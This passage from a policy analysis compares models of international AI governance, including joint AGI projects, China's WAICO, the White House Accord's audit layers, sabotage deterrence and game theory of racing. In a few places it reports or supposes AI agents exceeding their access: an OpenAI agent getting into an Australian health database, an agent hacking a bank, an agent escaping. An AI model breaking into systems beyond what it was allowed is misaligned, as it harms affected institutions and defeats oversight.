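| Hogarth's island (2023) | Illegal for superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hassabis's CERN for AI | Another body would watch for unsafe projects | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAGIC (2023) | Banned above about 10²⁴ operations | Not specified | Member states, in unspecified shares |
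| Guerreschi's Global AI Lab (2023) | Dangerous AI banned | The lab, with equal rights of use for members | Member states and companies |
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Members need approval above 10²⁷ operations | The project, with encrypted parts held by the founders | Members and private investors, in proportion to their shares |

The gaps matter because a frontier laboratory costs far more than any of its scientific precedents. CERN's annual budget is about 1.2 billion Swiss francs, or roughly $1.5 billion. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, spent over 30 times as much on capital investments in 2024, more than $50 billion, mostly for servers and data centres. A pure research laboratory would need less, since much of this equipment serves Alphabet's customers, but the difference would still be very large.

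Governments are unlikely to find that much money every year for research that earns nothing. An AGI project could instead follow Intelsat's example, selling access to its models and paying its investors a return. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members split that in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. But needing to earn back such sums would put the project under pressure to release its models early, one of the pressures joint ownership was supposed to remove.

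*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggests sharing the gains without a joint laboratory. Companies would keep developing AGI under government rules, while investors around the world bought shares in them. The paper argues that this would be more practical than a new CERN or Intelsat if AGI is close. The arrangement could spread the profits more widely, at least among people with money to invest, but the companies would still compete to build AGI first.

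### Would it add a racer?

A joint project can easily make the race worse. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls for a European laboratory to build Europe's own models because the continent is behind the United States and China. The think tank presents this as a way to make AI trustworthy and reduce dependence on foreign companies. The laboratory might weaken an American or Chinese monopoly, but it would also give both countries another competitor.

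MacAskill's project would have a more mixed effect. It would merge the American side of the race into one effort, and a larger lead could give that effort time to pause at dangerous moments. But it would also fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which MacAskill accepts would bring AGI sooner. China could buy shares but would not be a founder. The Chinese government might see the project as an American attempt to win the race with its allies' money.

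Under his proposal, countries outside the project that gave up frontier training would get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that carried on would be shut out of trade in AI. This might well persuade a country with no frontier developer, but China would have to rely on a promise from an organisation that would soon have superintelligence while China had none.

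Intelsat's success is little help in solving this problem. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and it would have done Intelsat's members no great harm even if it had grown. But a rival AGI project could be dangerous even if it was well behind the joint project.

If the United States and China both joined and stopped all other frontier work, the project would end the race between them, as long as neither cheated. They would still have to accept nearly everything that a ban requires, including limits on their own companies and checks on their data centres, so the project would face much the same political obstacles. It could make a ban easier to accept, because it would give members something in return and leave a lawful route to advanced AI. But it would also keep developing the systems that a ban is meant to prevent, and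 a single theft could give one to a government outside the agreement.

The order in which states act therefore matters a great deal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums, turn them into a treaty and then create the laboratory, which would then have few competitors. If governments built the laboratory first and hoped to agree on limits later, it would start as one more competitor, and they would have a reason to delay the limits until it was ahead.

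## Fifth view: a body that spreads access to AI

A joint AGI project would mainly suit countries that have money, chips or scientists to contribute. Many other governments see exclusion as the most immediate danger. They expect a few companies and states to build the technology, set its price and decide who may use it, so they want a world body to start by sharing models, computing power and skills. China has founded a treaty organisation around this demand, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

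### The demand for access

Developing countries were asking for access to AI well before WAICO existed. When the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. According to Xinhua, Iraq argued that AI could transform public services, education and health, but only if a fair international framework secured access and kept the gap between countries from widening. Iraq also wanted developing countries to participate fully in shaping the rules.

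Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, and most other countries have had little say in how AI is governed. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. That is about two thirds of those that sent delegations. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

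Supporters of this view argue that access is also a matter of safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, Xinhua reported. The UN panel found in November that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model could therefore pass every test in English and still give dangerous answers in another language. Speakers of that language are the most likely to notice, but they need computing power and training to run the tests.

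Vaccines are a discouraging precedent. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, helped run COVAX, which bought Covid-19 vaccines for countries that could not secure their own. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries had reserved much of the early supply, and India, home to one of its main suppliers, restricted exports that spring. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. Poorer countries would probably have waited longer without it, but it could not make governments release doses they wanted to keep. A body that shared AI would depend on its suppliers in the same way.

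### What the WAICO agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the divide between countries, and to address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI.

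To pursue these aims, WAICO would match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. It would also help members build skills and coordinate their rules and technical standards, encourage joint work on open-source AI, and support the UN's own work on AI governance.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Organs | A Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members |
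| Decisions | Consensus; if every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting |
| Funding | Annual contributions from members, outside contributions that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| Membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval |
| Exit | At least one year's notice; a departing member still owes its unpaid contributions |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications |

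None of the functions that Magliveras lists for WAICO involves inspection, licensing or penalties, so it would do little to reassure a government that feared a secret project in another country. The organisers presented the lack of such controls as an advantage. Shortly after the signing, Xinhua reported that membership would not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but its present functions are limited to aligning members' rules and building consensus.

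The voting rule looks generous to small states. With 38 members, 26 would form a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. China would have no veto. The United States kept much more formal control over Intelsat, where it began with 61% of the votes. But Intelsat owned satellites and awarded valuable contracts, while WAICO will at first own very little, so China has given up less than the United States would have by accepting a similar rule at Intelsat.

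Money may matter more than votes. The Council will set each member's annual contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and may consider the member's level of development and ability to pay. Governments, companies and individuals can also contribute, as long as their gifts do not distort WAICO's aims. If the regular budget were small and China paid for most of the projects, China could have a large say in what WAICO did without needing to win votes.

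### Who has joined?

The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam also signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members as of 9 November.

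Most of these countries still have to ratify the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Three days later the ministry still described WAICO as an organisation being set up. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November. Unless another signatory has also ratified, the agreement is one ratification short of taking effect.

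The low threshold would let WAICO start work quickly, but perhaps with very few members. With three members, two would form a quorum, and both would have to vote in favour unless one abstained. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then amount to a bilateral arrangement. He also doubts that several groups of states will ever want to join, including the European Union, which already has its own AI law.

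### Public good or Chinese influence?

In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to calls from the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

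China has made some practical offers to go with these speeches. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, lists them in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026): training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres in other regions, and an AI-powered weather warning system. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the supplier's government later decides. Customers can more easily lose access to American models that they reach over the internet, as the brief withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed. Blablová thinks such changes in American policy could make China look like the more predictable partner.

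Critics see the same activities as a way of spreading Chinese influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS that WAICO belongs to a wider Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. He argues that an organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and builds networks can gradually make China's principle of "cyber sovereignty", which gives each state broad control over its own internet and information, seem normal. He says its members may then promote the principle at the UN.

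Blablová puts less weight on formal rules. She expects Chinese standards to spread mainly through infrastructure and models, and thinks WAICO could give China a steady group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, also sees a commercial motive. She argues that if Chinese open-weight models become the default in poorer countries, they will take customers and pricing power from American companies.

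The two readings are compatible. The United States founded Intelsat partly to win influence in poorer countries, but those countries still got a satellite network. A health ministry that receives a useful Chinese model benefits even if China gains an ally. WAICO has hardly begun to operate, so the critics base their case on China's incentives and its record elsewhere. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now, and Blablová thinks WAICO may mostly collect projects that China already runs with individual countries.

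WAICO's actions will provide better evidence. The critics would have a much stronger case if its matching service offered only Chinese products, or if China reserved training and equipment for countries that supported it at the UN. A service that also helped members use American, European or Indian models would be closer to the public good Xi described, as would independent safety tests of the models on offer. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones, so members would have good reason to ask for such tests.

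Developers could also stop releasing free models. García Herrero points out that a company cannot charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download, and that fierce competition in China is already reducing profits. Chinese developers may eventually keep their best models to themselves. WAICO is supposed to encourage open-source development, which is much weaker than a duty to release models. Its members could end up with permanent access to old models but no right to new ones.

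Some supporters of the idea wanted a much stronger organisation. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes a WAICO that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. It would also have a shared pool of computing power and a technology transfer fund financed by its most advanced members. Huang's article came out eight days after the agreement was signed. The agreement includes some of what Huang proposes, such as training and technical cooperation, but its functions do not include monitoring compliance or a guaranteed transfer of money and chips from rich members to poor ones.

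### The Bridgetown summit

The UN is also pursuing access, and has tied it more closely to safety. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. It produced a document called the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which includes a request for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity, from foundations and financial institutions as well as from governments and companies. According to Xinhua, participants also suggested that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, so that each country has a basic level of computing power.

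A regional pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, before buildings, electricity and staff. It could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling on training in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 12 days. It would need more than 30 years to perform 10²⁷, the level at which MacAskill's AGI project would require approval. The region could use the pool to run existing models, test them and adapt them to local languages, but not to compete at the frontier.

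Such a pool would therefore add very little to the race to build AGI. For the same reason, it would not break a monopoly on the most advanced models. The region might also need the US government's permission to buy the chips, because American companies design most of the best ones and the government controls their export.

At the summit, Guterres requested a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. He wanted it within a year, but the call from Bridgetown is only for governments to begin discussions. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap between countries in their ability to manage AI risks.

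Mottley wanted buyers to have more control. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Such a switch could protect a ministry or bank that relied on a faulty model, but it would not stop an agent attacking the country from servers abroad. She also thought that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

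Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large AI company could refuse its terms and lose little. A group of countries buying together would be harder to refuse. allAfrica reports that President Macron made a similar argument in a video message to the summit, proposing that companies be required to accept the principles of his Paris call before entering a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A body set up to spread access could also help its members demand safer products, even if it had no inspectors of its own.

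### Countries that want both access and control

At least three countries, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, have both signed the WAICO agreement and backed the Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control. Kazakhstan sent its deputy prime minister, who is also its minister for AI, to sign in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between a Chinese organisation that offers access and a mainly European proposal for oversight. Both causes also came up in Bridgetown. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, believed the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Supporting both has required little of these countries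 so far, because WAICO puts few restrictions on its members and the Call has not yet produced an institution.

The IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan is an example of how access and control can work together. Since 2019 it has held low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal fuel supply breaks down for political or other non-commercial reasons. A country can buy from the reserve only if it has a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The reserve is meant to make supply reliable, so that countries have less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons.

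The same combination would be harder to arrange for AI. Uranium fuel runs out, so a reactor operator has to keep buying more, which gives the supplier some leverage. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it without the supplier. An access body could attach stronger conditions to shared chips or to models that stayed on its own servers, but members would then depend on that body much as they now fear depending on foreign companies.

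Access and control would conflict most sharply over a powerful new open-weight model. Suppose independent testers found that it could help people make biological weapons. Supporters of control would want the developer to withhold it, while a country with no comparable model might see that decision as another way of excluding it. WAICO's agreement has no procedure for judging whether such a model is too dangerous to share, and the Call for Control does not specify who would judge.

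## Sixth view: no central body

Opponents of a world council do not want a global institution to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release, but they disagree about the alternative. The US government wants each country to govern AI for itself. Others would rely on an American-led alliance, on rivals' fear of sabotage, or on the many institutions that already deal with parts of the problem.

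### The American case for national authority

The Trump administration argued in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that international bodies often promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that the administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to use American technology.

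Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, stated this position at the UN Security Council that September. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted a change of tone from earlier American statements.

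Trump repeated the message to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He also compared people who fear AI to those who predicted disaster from global warming. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures.

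Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in Delhi that February. He said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He favoured rules for particular uses and sectors. He offered other countries American chips and models, loans to pay for them, and technical volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps.

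The best argument for national authority is that states can enforce their rules. A government can fine a company, search its offices and prosecute its managers, and in a democracy voters can remove a government that does this badly. No world body has comparable powers. Countries can also try different rules and copy those that work, whereas a mistake in a global treaty would affect every member until they agreed to correct it.

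Kratsios's comparison with nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned out of fear, is less convincing. National regulators, not the IAEA, license power stations, and high costs and local opposition also held the industry back. The history of nuclear power may be a warning against excessive regulation, but it does not support leaving regulation to national governments.

The main objection to relying on national authority is that AI can do harm across borders. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how sovereignty would protect Americans if someone abroad started a pandemic with a pathogen that AI had helped design.

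According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Australian prime minister revealed a smaller incident on the day Bengio spoke, in which one of OpenAI's agents got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can make the intrusion a crime, but it has little say in how an American company trains and tests its agents. National authority protects the countries that host frontier developers much better than it protects other countries.

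American officials accept some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described continuing talks with allies about responding to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration has also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It mainly objects to permanent institutions with authority over American companies.

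### The White House Accord

A week after his UN speech, Trump announced an alternative. He and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

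1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

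The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

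The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, each will have an external auditor about three months after signing, while the UN's review of its own two AI bodies cannot begin until September 2027. The controls also apply during training, before the public can use a model. The signatories include the developers of the leading American models, which no international agreement has yet covered in full.

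The four layers closely resemble how American listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires those audits, and a public regulator can punish false accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress also created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors, because auditors paid by their clients have a reason to be lenient. The AI accord leaves out the government's role in this system. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the board committee, and no one would have to tell a public authority.

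The administration has other ways to pressure AI companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such interventions show that a national government can stop a developer when it wants to. But they don't depend on an auditor's findings, so companies and foreign governments can't predict when the next one will come.

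The leaders of two of the companies had asked for more than the accord provides. Six days before the signing, Sam Altman urged the Security Council to support common international standards for measuring AI capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do, and an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, understood them to mean that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

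The accord also does not change the international race. An American company that delayed a model because of a bad audit would still have to worry about Chinese developers, who have signed no comparable agreement.

### A coalition of allies

Some people who doubt that the whole world can agree would have the United States and its allies lead, and offer everyone else terms. The AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield worked out a detailed version in 2025, in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-Led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. It has four parts:

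- **National regulation** would apply above set amounts of compute. Regulators could require risk assessments, approval before training or release, and reports on how data centres are used.
- **An International AI Agency** would help align these national systems and monitor them.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would bar exports of advanced chips to states whose regulation the agency had not certified.
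- **An allied project**, run by governments and companies together under American leadership, could carry out the frontier training runs.

The agency and the chip agreement overlap heavily with the inspection view. Trager and colleagues also want an international organisation to certify states, and its members to withhold chips from states that fail. The main difference is the fourth part, the allied project. Under the certification plan, licensed companies in any certified state could train frontier models. If the allied project did the training, a country could pass every inspection and buy all the chips it wanted but still have no say in the most advanced AI. Belfield argues that such a project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state.

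In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a more openly competitive "entente" of democracies. They would secure their supply chains, build advanced AI quickly and slow their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would apply pressure through military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would see that they were better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

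The coalition's main strength is its control over chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply essential machines to the factories. The United States also has several times as much AI computing power as all the signatories of the Call for Control combined. An allied coalition could therefore set meaningful conditions without waiting for China's consent or a UN vote.

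China would have good reason to resist. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Chip restrictions also give China more reason to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the coalition will lose its leverage over China and over any country that can buy Chinese chips.

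Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that an alliance cannot win a race to build something nobody knows how to control. Supporters can answer that a large lead would give the alliance time for safety work, but its companies would have to use the time that way while competing with one another. In September 2026, Amodei himself asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

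Allies would also have to rely on American policy staying the same. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes were shut out. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. In Delhi, Kratsios complained that the rule had put partners such as India in a "second tier". A country that closed its market to Chinese AI in return for American chips could see the next administration change the terms.

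### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, think fear of sabotage could restrain the leading states even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. Since each state knows this, the threat should deter all of them from openly pursuing superintelligence.

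Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A state could begin with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the rival's data centres. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, which makes them much easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against a crash American programme to build superintelligence because China would notice it and might well respond with sabotage.

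If they are right, deterrence would work against both dangers that a world council is supposed to prevent. A state could not gain a monopoly, because its rivals would disable the project, and would have less reason to race for a prize it would not be allowed to keep. Nobody would need to ratify anything or admit inspectors. But at least four conditions would have to hold:

1. Each state can see a dangerous project in time.
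2. Both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack.
3. The attack stops the project, or delays it by much more than the time needed to repair the damage.
4. The victim does not respond by going to war.

Critics have concentrated on the first three. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments could miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed few extra chips, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that states could see enough, agree on clear red lines or do more than delay a determined rival. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that the red line would have to come well before superintelligence to leave time for a response.

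Mistakes would be a serious problem even for a very good intelligence service. If it had a 1% chance each month of wrongly concluding that a rival had crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be about 45%. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are not very encouraging either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI project might recover even faster if its staff had kept copies of the model's weights and could rent computing power elsewhere.

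Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is reasonably likely, even if it hopes to get away with the project. The original paper's main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation builds a better one. This would give governments an earlier trigger than superintelligence, but a blurry one, because developers can hand research over to AI gradually.

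The reply is strongest against the claim that deterrence would have no effect, because fear of sabotage probably would make some governments more careful. It is a much weaker argument for doing without an international body, since the threat of sabotage is safest when each side can prove that its ordinary data centres are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues want better communication and some form of verification for this reason. Deterrence may be more useful for persuading rivals to accept inspectors than as a substitute for inspection.

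### Many overlapping institutions

The last argument against a world council is that AI raises too many different problems for one organisation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The G7 has a code of conduct for developers, the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights, and technical bodies write standards for companies. Defenders of this arrangement would improve the existing institutions and add new ones only where there are gaps.

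In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single central organisation with a fragmented system on six considerations, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements.

| Consideration | Likely effect of a central body | Favours centralisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | More influence over states and other institutions | Yes |
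| Efficiency and participation | Governments need to fund and attend fewer meetings | Yes |
| Slowness and brittleness | Slow to create, and hard to adapt when circumstances change | No |
| Breadth or depth | Strict rules keep states out, while rules that everyone accepts may be weak | No |
| Forum shopping | States have less chance to choose the institution that suits them | Depends on its design |
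| Policy coordination | One body can align different policies, though separate bodies sometimes manage this themselves | Depends on its design |

Forum shopping can be useful. Because UN weapons talks in the 1990s worked by consensus, they failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada and other supporters of a ban moved to a separate process and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but more than 160 countries have joined. If one organisation had controlled every negotiation on weapons, its most reluctant members could have blocked the treaty.

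Separate institutions can also work against each other for years. Under the Montreal Protocol, hydrofluorocarbons replaced some ozone-destroying chemicals. They are safe for the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol's members didn't agree to phase them down until 2016, almost 20 years after the Kyoto Protocol listed them among the gases to be cut. The members did eventually correct the problem, but there might not be that much time to correct a mistake with advanced AI.

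Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could be valuable, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves. Their six considerations are unweighted, so they cannot settle the choice. Someone who fears a catastrophe within a few years could reject a central body because it would take too long to build, or could decide that the present system is too weak to prevent the catastrophe.

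Much of the harm from fragmentation falls on small countries. Many of their governments first joined a discussion on AI at the UN's Global Dialogue, and their foreign ministries would find it hard to also follow the OECD, the technical standards bodies and several rival coalitions. Large companies can afford to attend everything, and they can choose which promises to make. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Declaration, which contains more specific commitments on shutting down models and protecting whistleblowers.

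More institutions would not necessarily fill the most important gap either, which is that no existing institution has the right to enter a frontier developer's data centre and check what it is training. A network of forums can share information and agree on testing methods, but governments would still have to give someone the right to inspect.

Incident reporting will be an early test of whether separate agreements can work together. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration both include promises or requests to share reports of serious incidents, the United States and China have their own arrangement, and Bengio has asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. With a common definition, governments could compare incidents across countries without a new world body. If each agreement uses its own, a developer could report an escaped agent to one group of governments while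 another group, perhaps including the country whose systems the agent had entered, heard nothing.

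## Would rival states agree to stop racing?

A body that limits frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to slow its developers. Analysts disagree about whether each would race whatever the other did, or would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous each government believes the race to be. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why that belief matters.

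### Two games

Suppose two equally matched states, A and B, are deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Winning is worth 100. Losing is worth 20, because the loser has to live on the winner's terms. If both hold back, they develop AI slowly, share the gains and get 60 each. A state that races alone is sure to win, but any race, even by one state, may end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

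If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 54 by racing and 18 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 54, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both held back.

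Now suppose the risk is 50% and nothing else has changed:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. A's best choice is now to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

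With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk passes 40%, because a lone racer's expected prize then falls below 60. Each side still needs some trust in the other. If the risk is 50%, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the risk is 80%, a one-in-six chance is enough.

Restraint also depends on how much governments think an agreement is worth. One that gave up most of AI's benefits might be worth only 30 to each side, and the risk would then have to pass 70% before restraint could last. Governments would therefore have to believe the risk was higher to accept a long ban than to accept slower development with shared gains.

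The balance of power also matters. If A had an 80% chance of winning, an open race at 10% risk would be worth about 76 to it. A would then refuse an equal split of 60, even if inspectors could guarantee that B would comply. A deal that preserved A's lead might give A 84 and B 36. A would keep to that deal at any risk above 16%, but B would do so only above 64%. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1946.

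Finally, a second racer might add to the danger. If the risk were 50% with one state racing and 90% with two, a state whose rival was racing would get 10 by staying out and 6 by joining. It should then stay out whether or not its rival raced.

Analysts disagree about which game describes the AI race. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that it is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because racing makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that American restraint would serve American interests by making a frightened rival less likely to start a preventive war. This would make racing less attractive even to a government that thought AI itself was fairly safe.

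On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the example above, they would tolerate any risk up to 40%. Most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers put the risk well below 40%. If governments share the typical researcher's estimate, they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma.

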